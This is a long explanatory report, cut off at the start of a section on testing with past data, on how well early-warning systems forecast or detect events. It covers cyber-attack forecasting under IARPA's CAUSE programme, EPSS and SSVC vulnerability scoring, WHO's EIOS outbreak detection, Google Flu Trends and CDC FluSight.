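IARPA, the agency that funded EMBERS, ran a programme called CAUSE from 2016 to 2019 to forecast attacks on particular companies. Attackers usually scout a target, look for a weakness and acquire tools before they strike, and some of this activity leaves traces outside the target's own network. The research teams looked for these traces on social media and on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software such as Tor. IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015), a presentation to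 possible contractors, also suggested studying black-market sales of exploits (working methods of attacking a flaw).

Each warning had to give a probability, the type of attack, the attacker, the target and the expected time. Software had to send the warnings without anyone filtering them and record the evidence for each. People still chose the response. The programme's manager, Robert Rahmer, told Daly (2019) that the goal was to automate forecasts, "not mitigation activities".

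IARPA planned to score the warnings much as MITRE had scored EMBERS, with up to one point each for the type, attacker, target and time. For the target, a warning earned a quarter of a point each for the right industry, organisation, network address and software flaw, but nothing for any detail that came after a mistake. IARPA again counted lead time until the first report of the incident, but added "utility time", which ran until the attack itself. The presentation gives an invented example, in which an attack takes place on 4 August and the first report of it comes on 10 August:

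| Warning sent | Stated probability | Lead time | Utility time | Probability score | Quality (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 25% | 9 days | 3 days | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 3 August | 40% | 7 days | 1 day | 0.64 | 3.08 |
| 6 August | 75% | 4 days | 0 days | 0.94 | 3.67 |

The warning of 6 August has the best scores for probability and quality, and a lead time of four days, but it went out two days after the attack, so it is a detection rather than a forecast. IARPA wanted both detections and forecasts. By the last phase of the programme, its targets were a mean lead time of five days, a mean utility time of three days, a recall of 80%, and fewer than one false warning in ten.

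### What the EFFECT team found

EFFECT, one of the CAUSE teams, published many of its results. The University of Southern California (USC) led the team, and USC Information Sciences Institute's *Learning to Predict Cyber Attacks* lists Arizona State University, Raytheon BBN and Lockheed Martin among the partners. Companies supplied records of malicious emails, staff visits to malicious websites, and malware on company computers. The researchers used the pseudonyms Armstrong for a defence company and Dexter for a financial company.

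*DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that collected posts from more than 400 forums and markets and picked out those that named a known software flaw. It then applied rules learned from companies' records. One example rule gives a 40–50% chance that Armstrong, one of the companies, will receive a malicious email exactly three days after users of certain forums mention Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. The system kept a rule only if it gave a higher chance of attack than on an ordinary day.

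The developers compared DARKMENTION with a baseline that sent a random number of warnings each day, based on how often attacks had happened before. They scored both with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R). DARKMENTION's average F1 was 45% higher than the baseline's for Armstrong and 57% higher for Dexter. But adding up the monthly results for Armstrong shows that it also sent more than twice as many warnings:

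| Armstrong, July–September 2017 | DARKMENTION | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 174 | about 73 |
| Correct warnings | 41 | about 21 |
| Precision | 24% | 29% |
| Recall (113 attacks) | 36% | 19% |

The random warnings were right slightly more often, so some or all of DARKMENTION's advantage may have come from sending more warnings rather than from anything hackers wrote. The test was hard because a warning had to name the exact day, while MITRE had allowed EMBERS a week either way. It also counted every warning, although an analyst using the system could have discarded the weakest warnings after reading the posts behind them.

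Deb, Lerman and Ferrara (2018), in *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment*, studied the mood of hackers' posts instead of their topics. They rated 432,060 posts from 113 forums as positive or negative and tested whether changes in a forum's mood came before attacks on two defence companies. They ran 42 comparisons, covering two companies, three types of attack and seven months. A model that used a forum's mood had the best F1 score in 15 of them. Two simple base-rate models, one of which allowed for the day of the week, had the best score in a combined 23. Each month's comparison included many forum models and only a handful of others, so it was easier for a forum model to come first by luck.

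Luck may also explain some of the signals. For each company, the researchers compared 113 forums, three measures of mood, three types of attack and 31 time lags, which makes about 31,500 correlations. About three of these should pass a 1-in-10,000 significance test by chance. For one company, the paper's list of the best signals has 11 that pass, but several come from the same forum at neighbouring lags.

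None of the models predicted a sudden change well. In November 2017, malicious emails at one of the companies rose to 426, from 71 the month before. The model with the best score that month correctly predicted 16% of them.

Other EFFECT papers were more encouraging. *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (Goyal, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) found that web signals improved on forecasts made from past attacks alone. *Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis on the darkweb hacker forums* (Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues, 2018) used records of who replied to whom to identify "experts", whose posts about important flaws drew many replies, and to measure how closely other users were connected to them. A model based on these connections predicted whether Armstrong would be attacked on a given day with an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.37 for random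 guessing. Rahmer told Daly that the outside signals showed promise but were individually weak.

### Why successful attacks are harder to predict

A company's defences stop nearly all attacks, so a model that forecasts the successful ones has little to learn from. Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data*, model this by assuming that each attempt gets through independently with probability p. If there are μ attempts a day on average, with variance σ², their model implies that filtering multiplies the correlation between one day's count and a later day's by

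σ² / (σ² + μ(1 − p)/p)

USC's institute received an average of 2,233 unwanted or malicious emails a day, with a standard deviation of 1,733. If one in 10,000 got through at random, a signal's correlation with the daily number that got through would be about 34% of its correlation with the number received, because most of the variation in the smaller number would be luck.

Tavabi and colleagues found prediction even harder with realistic filtering, which removed the most common kinds of unwanted email first, such as marketing, and kept the most dangerous. Forecast errors rose faster than when they removed emails at random, and a neural network lost most of its advantage over a simpler model. A company's data are therefore least useful for predicting the emails it most wants to predict.

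The records also depend partly on judgement. Rahmer said that security staff differ in how they detect, classify and report incidents, which made it hard to compile a reliable list of attacks for training and scoring.

Even an accurate warning of this kind may not be very useful. Armstrong recorded more than one attack a day, so its staff would learn little from a forecast of a malicious email on Thursday. A forecast of which software flaw an attacker will use would be more useful, because staff could fix the flaw. Rahmer named such forecasts among the promising results of CAUSE.

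### EPSS and SSVC

FIRST's EPSS forecasts how likely a published software flaw is to be exploited anywhere in the world in the next 30 days, and it is updated daily. It uses information such as the software's maker, the flaw's age, public exploit code and online discussion. A machine-learning model identifies which of these have been associated with past exploitation. The first version used only 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet, while the third, from 2023, used about 1,500.

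EPSS has an easier task than CAUSE had, because it does not need to predict the victim. It also has far more examples. Empirical Security, which now develops the model, reports in *Introducing EPSS v4* that the data showed attackers exploiting about 12,000 different flaws each month, whereas Armstrong's records had 113 attacks in three months.

Before EPSS, security teams mostly relied on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and many still do. It rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker could reach it and how much damage would follow. The score doesn't forecast attacks, since attackers may never exploit a severe flaw.

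Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019, produces an instruction instead of a number. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe the version from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It asks four questions:

- Is there no sign of exploitation, a public demonstration, or an active attack?
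- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- Could an attacker automate the early stages of the attack?
- Would the harm to the organisation's work and to the public be low, medium or high?

The answers lead through a decision tree to one of four instructions:

| Instruction | What CISA advises |
|---|---|
| Track | Fix the flaw on the normal schedule |
| Track* | Fix it on the normal schedule, but watch it more closely |
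| Attend | Involve supervisors and fix it sooner than normal |
| Act | Involve senior leaders too and fix it as soon as possible |

EPSS is therefore an advisory-only system, while SSVC makes recommendations. SSVC is also based mainly on current conditions, including what attackers have already done, whereas EPSS estimates what they will do next.

### One flaw in both systems

The flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-68613 shows how differently the two systems work. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructed the scores it received after it was published on 19 December 2025. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 but an EPSS probability of only 3.5%. By 18 January, its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had given it a lower CVSS score of 8.8. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list (KEV) on 11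 March.

The 30 days covered by the January forecast had ended by then. The forecast may still have been right, because the list records when CISA added a flaw, not when attackers started using it.

Under SSVC, the KEV listing means that exploitation is rated "active". Suppose an analyst decides that an attacker would gain total control but could not automate the early stages of the attack. The instruction is then Track if the potential harm is low, Attend if it is medium and Act if it is high. If the attacker could automate those stages, the instruction would be Attend if the potential harm is low and Act if it is medium or high.

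A museum and a hospital could therefore get different instructions about the same flaw on the same day, even though both would see the same EPSS probability. Koscinski and colleagues found such differences among 13 Microsoft flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. All 13 were rated Act when the potential harm was high, but five were rated Track when it was low.

### How accurate is EPSS?

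The most favourable figures come from the developers. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives version 5, released on 15 June 2026, a score of 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. The measure seems similar to average precision, for which a random ranking scores about the share of flaws that were exploited. If so, attackers were exploiting roughly one published flaw in 40.

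The company had also compared version 4 with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. That rule covered about 75% of the flaws that attackers exploited over the following 30 days, but it required fixing half of all published flaws, around 120,000. Attackers exploited only 6% of the flaws it selected. An EPSS threshold with roughly the same coverage would require fixing only 6% of all flaws, and attackers exploited 47% of those.

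Martinuz and Ceravolo ran an outside test of version 4. They took each new flaw 30 days after publication and excluded those already on CISA's list. They then identified the flaws a team would choose if it could examine only 5%, and counted how many of those CISA added to its list over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Number the team could examine | Flaws listed later | Caught with EPSS | Caught with CVSS |
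|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March–31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| 1 January–31 March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Random selection would have caught about two of the 40 flaws and fewer than one of the 11. EPSS was clearly useful in 2025, but it missed 24 of the 40, and the CVSS selection also missed 21 of those.

The result for early 2026 is too close to show which score was better. CVSS scores have only one decimal place, so thousands of flaws share a score of 9.8, and the team has to choose among them another way. Martinuz and Ceravolo took the oldest first. Other choices among the tied flaws would have caught from one to five of the 11, and a random choice would have caught 2.6 on average. In 2025 no choice could have caught more than nine, so EPSS's advantage in that period did not depend on how ties were broken.

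Koscinski and colleagues judged EPSS much more harshly. They looked up monthly EPSS scores for 1,226 flaws on CISA's list and found that only 19.9% had ever scored 50% or higher before they were listed. Another 22.4% had no score before listing. Among the flaws that had a score before listing, about 26% reached 50%.

### Why the tests disagree

The three tests measured different things:

| Test | EPSS version | Flaws tested | What counted as exploitation | Cut-off |
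|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Security | 4 and 5 | Published flaws of all ages | Attacks in the developers' data | None, as it scored the whole ranking |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo | 4 | New flaws not yet on CISA's list | Listing by CISA within 180 days | Top 5% |
| Koscinski and colleagues | 1 to 3 | Flaws that CISA listed | Listing by CISA | Probability of 50% |

The measured accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on the outcome used to test it. EPSS's developers saw attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws in one month, roughly ten times as many as CISA had listed in total by the end of 2024. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* that CISA's list focuses on federal systems and can leave out dangerous flaws, such as those with no patch. A test based on the list could therefore count a correct EPSS prediction as a false alarm.

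The age of the flaws also affects how hard they are to forecast. Attackers keep using some flaws for years, and predicting that they will continue is like predicting that a war will continue. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that CISA had already listed, so their test was closer to forecasting the start of a new one, and EPSS unsurprisingly did worse on it.

The 50% threshold is the weakest part of Koscinski and colleagues' argument, because even a perfectly calibrated system can score most exploited flaws below it. Suppose such a system gives 10,000 flaws a 2% chance of exploitation and another 100 flaws an 80% chance. Attackers will exploit about 200 flaws in the first group and 80 in the second, so more than 70% of the exploited flaws will have had a score of only 2%. The study shows that a team that waited for 50% would miss most of the flaws on CISA's list, but not that the probabilities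 were wrong. It also could not measure false alarms, because it looked only at flaws that attackers had exploited.

CVSS, which scores severity, gave 12 of the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws a score of 7 or more, while EPSS gave nine of them less than a 10% chance of exploitation and had no score for three. But CVSS also placed more than half of the 600 flaws in the study in its top three bands, and a team can always catch more exploited flaws by treating most flaws as urgent.

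### What AI-driven discovery changes

AI systems are finding software flaws, adding to a list that was already growing quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo's figures work out to about 138 new flaws a day in the 2025 period and 181 a day in early 2026, but they don't show how many AI found. According to Empirical Security, the AI company Anthropic has recommended EPSS to teams preparing for a surge.

A larger list makes a good ranking more valuable, but it could also make the ranking less accurate. EPSS was trained on data from a period when people found most of the flaws and wrote most of the exploits. If AI finds many flaws that nobody attacks, a smaller share of flaws will be attacked and EPSS's probabilities will tend to be too high. They will tend to be too low if AI makes exploits easier and quicker to write. Both could happen at once for different kinds of software, so the direction of the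 overall error is hard to predict.

Fast attacks are a particular problem for EPSS, which relies partly on public exploit code and online discussion. An attacker who privately uses AI to write an exploit within hours of a flaw's publication produces neither. EPSS also scores only published flaws, so it gives no warning about one that an attacker has found with AI and nobody else knows about.

Cheaper attacks could also change which targets are worth attacking. Hellsten and colleagues explain that flaws in power-substation equipment have very low EPSS scores because criminals find it hard to make money from exploiting them. Those scores would become misleading if AI made such attacks cheap enough to attract attackers with other motives.

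Retraining EPSS can correct some of these errors once new data arrive. Version 3 lost a little accuracy in the two years before version 4 replaced it, but conditions were changing more slowly then. Martinuz and Ceravolo's test for early 2026 covers some of the recent growth, but its 11 listed flaws are too few to show whether AI has made EPSS worse.

### How a probability becomes a patching rule

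With 181 new flaws a day, a security team can't discuss each one, so it needs a rule for choosing which to fix. It might fix everything above an EPSS score of 10%, or the top 5% of flaws each month. A fixed threshold creates more work as more high-scoring flaws appear, while a fixed quota keeps the workload the same but leaves more of the dangerous flaws unfixed, possibly without the team noticing. The rule also has to specify how to break ties, which decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places on Martinuz and Ceravolo's list for CVSS in 2025.

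The threshold formula from the first section, F/(F + M), can help set the rule, but it needs the chance that attackers will use a flaw against the company, while EPSS estimates the chance that they will exploit it anywhere. Suppose a flaw has an EPSS score of 10%, and attackers who exploit it will hit one in 50 of the companies that have it on a public server. The risk to such a company is 0.2%. If a needless fix costs $1,000 and a successful attack costs $1 million, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the company should fix the flaw. If the flaw is instead on an internal machine that such attackers would reach in only one company in 1,000, the risk is 0.01% and the fix can wait, even though the EPSS score is the same.

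The 30-day period may not suit the organisation either. A power company might be able to shut down a substation for updates only once a year. Hellsten and colleagues convert the 30-day probability p into a yearly one:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

A 30-day probability of 0.5% becomes about 5.9% over a year if the score stays constant. This assumption is naive, since the score of the flaw in the earlier example rose from 3.5% to 63.8% in just over three weeks.

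When a company's software uses a fixed threshold, a change to the model can change what its staff do. Version 5 of EPSS adjusted the probabilities as well as the ranking, so a company that fixed every flaw above 10% could have found a different set on its list on 15 June 2026, even though its rule and its computers were the same. Empirical Security sells "version stability" to customers who want to avoid this.

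## How early can disease outbreaks be detected or forecast?

Health agencies, like forecasters of war, find it much easier to predict how something familiar will develop than when something new will start. Influenza returns every winter, so a model can learn from past seasons and estimate how many flu patients hospitals will admit in the coming weeks. A model has very little to learn from when a virus is new, or when Ebola appears in a district that has never had it. Agencies therefore mostly try to detect new outbreaks quickly and save forecasting for diseases that are already spreading. The first alerts about COVID-19, in the last days of December 2019, concerned people in Wuhan who were already ill.

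### How EIOS turns news into signals

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a detection system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which it developed with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. According to The Brussels Times' *EU funds €4 million boost to WHO's pandemic intelligence system*, more than 125 countries use it, some of them for hazards other than disease.

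EIOS gathers articles and posts from news sites, social media, scientific journals and official bodies. *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022* reports about 15,000 sources. Software labels each item with categories from a list of more than 600, such as diseases and public health measures, and links place names to a geographical database. Users can filter items by source, category, place or language, and save their filters as a "board".

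EIOS is an advisory-only system. It gives users a sorted list of articles, and they decide which ones describe a real threat.

WHO released version 2.0 of EIOS to users in late September 2025 and officially launched it on 13 October. EIOS (2025) lists AI, new data sources and a more intuitive multilingual interface among the changes in its newsletter. Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* (2025) adds that the rebuilt platform can handle more sources and users. The AI may be less central than the launch publicity suggested, because WHO's *eios collaboration* page said before the launch that the first release would focus on the new interface and that advanced AI analysis would follow in later ones. The European Union is also preparing its own multilingual system, Epi+. Nine pilot countries will start using it in 2027, according to ECDC's *Preparations continue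 for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026).

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, has published a detailed account of how its staff use EIOS. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, describe the routine in 2023. Each weekday morning, one officer read the new articles on the team's board. An article produced a "signal" if the event it described met at least one of five criteria:

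- a serious effect on public health
- something unusual or unexpected
- a risk of international spread
- a risk of restrictions on travel or trade
- high media interest in Germany

The first four come from the International Health Regulations, the agreement that governs how countries report health threats to one another. The fifth is unrelated to how dangerous the event is, but a ministry needs to be able to answer questions about whatever is in the news.

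The officer then checked the signal against official sources. If it was genuine, the officer assessed how likely it was to affect Germany, how much harm it could do and how well the country could monitor and control it. At a daily meeting, the whole team reviewed this assessment and decided whether to report the signal. The team reported to the health ministry daily and to the foreign ministry weekly. Some signals went on to a weekly conference call with the health authorities of the German states.

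### What the Robert Koch Institute found

Seven current and recent officers rated the importance of 12 qualities that a surveillance system might need, and the evaluation kept the top seven: timeliness, sensitivity (recall), completeness, usefulness, positive predictive value (precision), flexibility and simplicity. The five it dropped included validity, meaning freedom from hoaxes and false signals, so the study doesn't show how often EIOS passed on reports of fake outbreaks.

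For two working weeks in July 2023, the duty officer screened the team's usual board while an evaluator screened a much wider one. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

| | Usual board | Wider board |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 56 | More than 1,000 |
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals found in the day's articles | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

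The wider board found one more signal but brought in more than 34,000 extra articles. With only 20 signals, a difference of one could easily be luck. The wider board also picked up signals earlier, but only by a median of half a day. The team took a median of two days to get a signal from a board into a report, or one day if days when nobody was on duty are excluded. Faster reporting could therefore save more time than reading more sources.

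The other four signals came from restricted official channels, such as the EU's warning system for health authorities, and scanning more news would not have replaced them.

Both recall figures are probably too high. The 20 signals were the ones the team had reported, so an outbreak that nobody noticed could not count as a miss. The study also counted a signal as detected by a board whenever it appeared in one of the board's articles, even if the person reading them missed it.

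In the completeness check, only 35 of the usual board's 56 sources were still active in December 2023. EIOS had marked five of the others as inactive, but the remaining 16 had supplied no articles for months and were not marked. An officer could easily miss this, because a feed that has stopped working looks the same as one with no relevant news.

Between February and August 2023, the team reported 223 signals, about half of them updates on earlier events, and 27 reached the weekly conference call. Five of the six officers agreed that EIOS helped them detect threats early, but only two agreed that the signals led to public health action. Two disagreed and two were neutral. Some officers counted informing a ministry as action, while others counted only what the ministry did next.

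### Evidence from the Americas and South Korea

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas, compared 17 countries before and after it trained their staff to use EIOS. PAHO (2025) reports that the share of health events first detected and reported by national authorities rose from 68% to 85% in the year after training. The table groups the results by how much countries used the system. The numbers of countries in each group were calculated from PAHO's percentages.

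| Use of EIOS after training | Countries | Events first reported by national authorities | Days taken to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 4 | 73% → 89% | 14 → 11 |
| Moderate | 3 | 35% → 75% | 27 → 19 |
| Ad hoc | 5 | 94% → 100% | 13 → 7 |
| Minimal | 3 | 80% → 74% | Not given |
| None | 2 | 50% → 33% | Not given |

The countries that used EIOS more than minimally got faster at reporting outbreaks, and the others got slower. These results are encouraging, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from EIOS. The countries decided for themselves how much to use it, and a government that was hiring more epidemiologists would probably have used EIOS more and also reported outbreaks faster without it. The groups are also tiny, and the improvement didn't rise steadily with use. Ad hoc users cut their reporting time by almost half, while frequent users cut theirs by about a fifth.

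*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at South Korea's disease control agency found 425 events in 99,945 articles between June and October 2023. They detected eight of these an average of 20 days before WHO listed them. That average covers only events the agency detected first, so it doesn't measure how often WHO was first. As with EMBERS, the lead time ends at a report of the event, here WHO's notice, rather than at the event itself.

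### AI summaries of outbreaks

Officers at the Robert Koch Institute found EIOS good for detecting signals but poor for documenting and reporting them. Language models could help with those two tasks. In *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025), researchers at the Joint Research Centre used several models together to extract facts from WHO's Disease Outbreak News reports. They put the facts in a knowledge graph, a database that stores them as links between things, such as a disease and a country.

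*The Digital Health Perspectives*, published by the Joint Research Centre (JRC) in July 2026, extends this work to other EIOS data and describes prototypes that write "storylines" of outbreaks. The software retrieves relevant reports, and a language model writes an account based on them. This gives the model current information and lets readers check the account against the reports. The JRC report still lists three serious limitations: the models invent facts, their knowledge is updated slowly, and it is difficult to see how they reach an answer.

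Using several models reduces the errors specific to any one of them, but it helps much less if the source is wrong, because models that read the same mistaken case count will probably all repeat it. The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), which describes the research as exploratory, found that AI could combine scattered outbreak information faster than people could by hand, but that human oversight was essential before anyone used such tools in real surveillance.

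Community health workers in the Democratic Republic of Congo recorded who was ill and whom the patients had met during an Ebola outbreak that began in 2026, and Anthropic's model Claude helped to analyse the digitised notes. Marie Roseline Belizaire of WHO's Africa office said in Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave*, a Romanian news report based on Euronews, that a situation report now takes an hour instead of a full working day. The analysis also identified possible new clusters, which allowed the authorities to send medical supplies early. Much of this account comes from a report by Anthropic, and the time saved doesn't show how accurate the situation reports were.

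### Google Flu Trends

An earlier system, Google Flu Trends, used people's web searches to try to speed up disease surveillance. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks how many doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but publishes its figures a week or two later. Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was meant to estimate the current level without that delay. Google's engineers tested 50 million search terms and kept those whose past frequency best matched the CDC's figures.

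Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived in spring, and Google revised the model. In the winter of 2012–13, the new version overestimated flu levels, at one point giving about twice the CDC's figure. David Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

Researchers gave two main explanations for the errors in Google Flu Trends. Google had fitted the first model to only 1,152 data points and had 50 million search terms to choose from, so many terms matched the flu data by coincidence. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rise and fall with flu because both happen in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine. When it began suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, people searched for flu more often even though no more of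 them had it. Other researchers blamed heavy news coverage, which may have led healthy people to look up symptoms.

Even a projection from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The searches still contained some useful information, and Lazer and colleagues got the best results by combining them with CDC data.

### How FluSight works

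The CDC has run a forecasting competition called FluSight almost every year since the winter of 2013–14. Teams from universities, companies and government submit forecasts each week. Since 2021–22, they have forecast how many patients hospitals will admit with laboratory-confirmed flu, nationally and in each state, usually one to four weeks ahead.

Each forecast consists of a median and a series of ranges, so forecasters have to state how uncertain they are, as teams did in the second VIEWS competition. For example, a team might forecast 100 admissions, with an 80% chance that the number will be between 85 and 115.

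The CDC scores these forecasts with the weighted interval score, which, like the closely related CRPS used for VIEWS, is lower for better forecasts. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take half the distance between the median and the actual number.
2. For each range, add its width multiplied by half the probability that the forecast leaves outside it. For an 80% range, that is a tenth of the width.
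3. If the actual number falls outside a range, add the distance by which it missed.
4. Divide the total by the number of ranges plus a half.

Suppose two teams forecast a median of 100 admissions. One gives an 80% range of 85 to 115 and the other gives 40 to 160.

| Actual admissions | Score for 85–115 | Score for 40–160 |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | (6 + 3) / 1.5 = 6 | (6 + 12) / 1.5 = 12 |
| 148 | (24 + 3 + 33) / 1.5 = 40 | (24 + 12) / 1.5 = 24 |

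A confident forecast scores better if the actual number falls inside its range and much worse if it doesn't. A team can't improve its average score by overstating or understating its certainty.

The CDC then compares each model's score with that of a baseline. The baseline uses last week's admissions as its median forecast for every coming week and adds a margin for normal variation. A relative score below 1 means the model beat the baseline. The CDC also takes the median of the teams' forecasts to form an "ensemble", which it uses to inform the public.

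### Did the models beat last week's number?

Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. These counts include the ensemble, which beat the baseline in both seasons, and the baseline itself. Counting only the models that teams submitted, 5 of 21 beat the baseline in the first season and 11 of 16 in the second. The first season was an unusually hard test because flu had only just returned after the pandemic and peaked very late. Teams also had little past data on hospital admissions, which hospitals were not required to report until February 2022.

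The ensemble's score was 18% better than the baseline's in the first season and 23% better in the second. It ranked second and then fifth overall, but the models that beat it would have been hard to pick in advance. The best model of 2022–23, which simulates how flu spreads, had done slightly worse than the baseline the year before. The ensemble was also more dependable across the country. It did at least as well as the baseline in 47 of 52 places in the first season and in all 52 in the second, while some individual models did very well in one state and very badly in another.

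Results were better in 2023–24. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the baseline outperformed only nine of the 28 models that teams submitted, and the ensemble outperformed all but one of them.

Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, reviewed ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25. The ensemble forecast was among the best every year, but no type of model was consistently the best. Statistical models generally beat simulations and machine learning when the target was visits to doctors, but that advantage disappeared when the target changed to hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. They may have learned from experience, but teams with poor models may also have been more likely to drop out.

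Europe has had a similar project, RespiCast, since 2023. It forecasts flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries, one to four weeks ahead. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers its first two winters. The ensemble beat both the individual models and a forecast of no change in most countries and weeks. It did relatively worse in some weeks, probably because fewer teams took part, data arrived late or the epidemic was changing. Its forecasts also tended to be overconfident, with ranges that were too narrow.

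### Why forecasts fail at turning points

FluSight's forecasts were overconfident too, especially when flu was rising or falling quickly. In 2022–23, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the actual number of admissions only 86% of the time one week ahead and 78% of the time four weeks ahead. These averages include many quiet weeks, but in late November 2022, as admissions climbed towards their peak, the one-week ranges contained the actual number in only 29% of places. In their worst week, the four-week ranges contained it in 15% of places.

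Forecasts are usually too low while an epidemic is growing and too high while it is shrinking. One reason is that the recent past, the best guide in most weeks, becomes misleading when the trend changes. This pattern is clearest in the baseline forecast, because it never predicts a rise or a fall.

Combining models can add to the problem. Suppose three models all expect weekly admissions to peak at 20,000, but disagree about when:

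| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Model B | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Model C | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Median | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Every model predicts a peak of 20,000 patients, but the median of their forecasts is a flat 10,000. A hospital manager who saw only the median would plan for half as many patients at the peak as every model predicted. Wide ranges around the median could show some of this risk, but FluSight's ranges were too narrow at these times.

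The same thing happened in 2023–24, a more ordinary season. The ensemble's 50% ranges for the country missed both the rise in November and the decline in January, and its 95% ranges were least reliable around the peak.

Some models do better at turning points, but researchers have struggled to identify them in advance. From October 2022 to January 2023, only one entry had 95% ranges that contained the actual number of admissions more than 80% of the time. That entry was based on human judgement and didn't qualify for the full-season ranking. Mathis and colleagues suggest giving models different weights at different stages of an epidemic. FluSight has also begun asking teams for the probability that admissions will rise or fall, which could preserve warnings that disappear when forecasters combine their numbers.

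### The CDC's outlook for a whole season

Hospitals need to plan staffing and beds more than four weeks ahead, so the CDC also publishes an outlook before each winter. In August 2025, it said that the combined peak of hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and RSV, another common respiratory virus, would probably be within 20% of the previous season's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* later found that the combined peak was 16.6 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, 15% below the previous season's 19.5 and within the expected range.

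This was a success, but it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The outlook amounted to "about the same as last year", which anyone could have said without a model. The individual diseases didn't all follow the same pattern:

| Disease | What the CDC expected in August | Previous peak per 100,000 | Actual peak per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Similar to the previous season or higher | 4.2 | 2.0 |
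| Flu | A moderate season | Not given | 13.3, a moderate season |
| RSV | Similar to the previous season | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The COVID-19 peak was less than half the previous season's. The CDC had updated its outlook in December, weeks before the peak, and still expected the two peaks to be similar. In its evaluation, the CDC counts the RSV forecast as correct because the peak was "approximately 20% lower", but a fall from 3.9 to 3.0 is 23%, slightly outside the range. RSV also peaked in late February instead of the usual December or January, so a children's hospital that relied on the combined forecast could have prepared enough beds but at the wrong time.

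For COVID-19, the CDC had also modelled two scenarios, one with a new variant that could partly evade people's immunity and one without. Both gave a median peak date of 10 January, within about a week of the actual peak, but the modelling overestimated its size. The CDC suggests several possible reasons. A large summer wave may have left more people immune, no such variant became common, and the variants in circulation may have caused milder illness. Hospitals may also have tested fewer patients or reported fewer cases, in which case some of the apparent error came from undercounting.

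## How can a warning system be tested when its warnings change events?

In a fair test of accuracy, the forecaster submits dated forecasts before the events happen, nobody can change them afterwards, and someone else records the outcomes. MITRE's scoring of EMBERS and the second VIEWS competition both worked this way. The model can use only information that existed on the day of the forecast, and it has to beat a strong baseline.

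Under these conditions, a system that forecasts a year ahead takes at least a year to test, so most developers test on past data first. As Mittermaier (2026) describes in *The role of theory in conflict prediction*, they usually hold back a small part of the data, such as the last available year, build the model on the rest and treat the held-back part as the future.

### How tests on past data flatter a system

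Held-back data stop being a fair test if developers use them to choose between models. Suppose a team has 20 models, and half of each model's warnings come true in the long run. If the team tests each model on 40 warnings, the luckiest one will typically get about 65% right. The team will choose that model and report a precision of 65%, but its precision in use will be about 50%.

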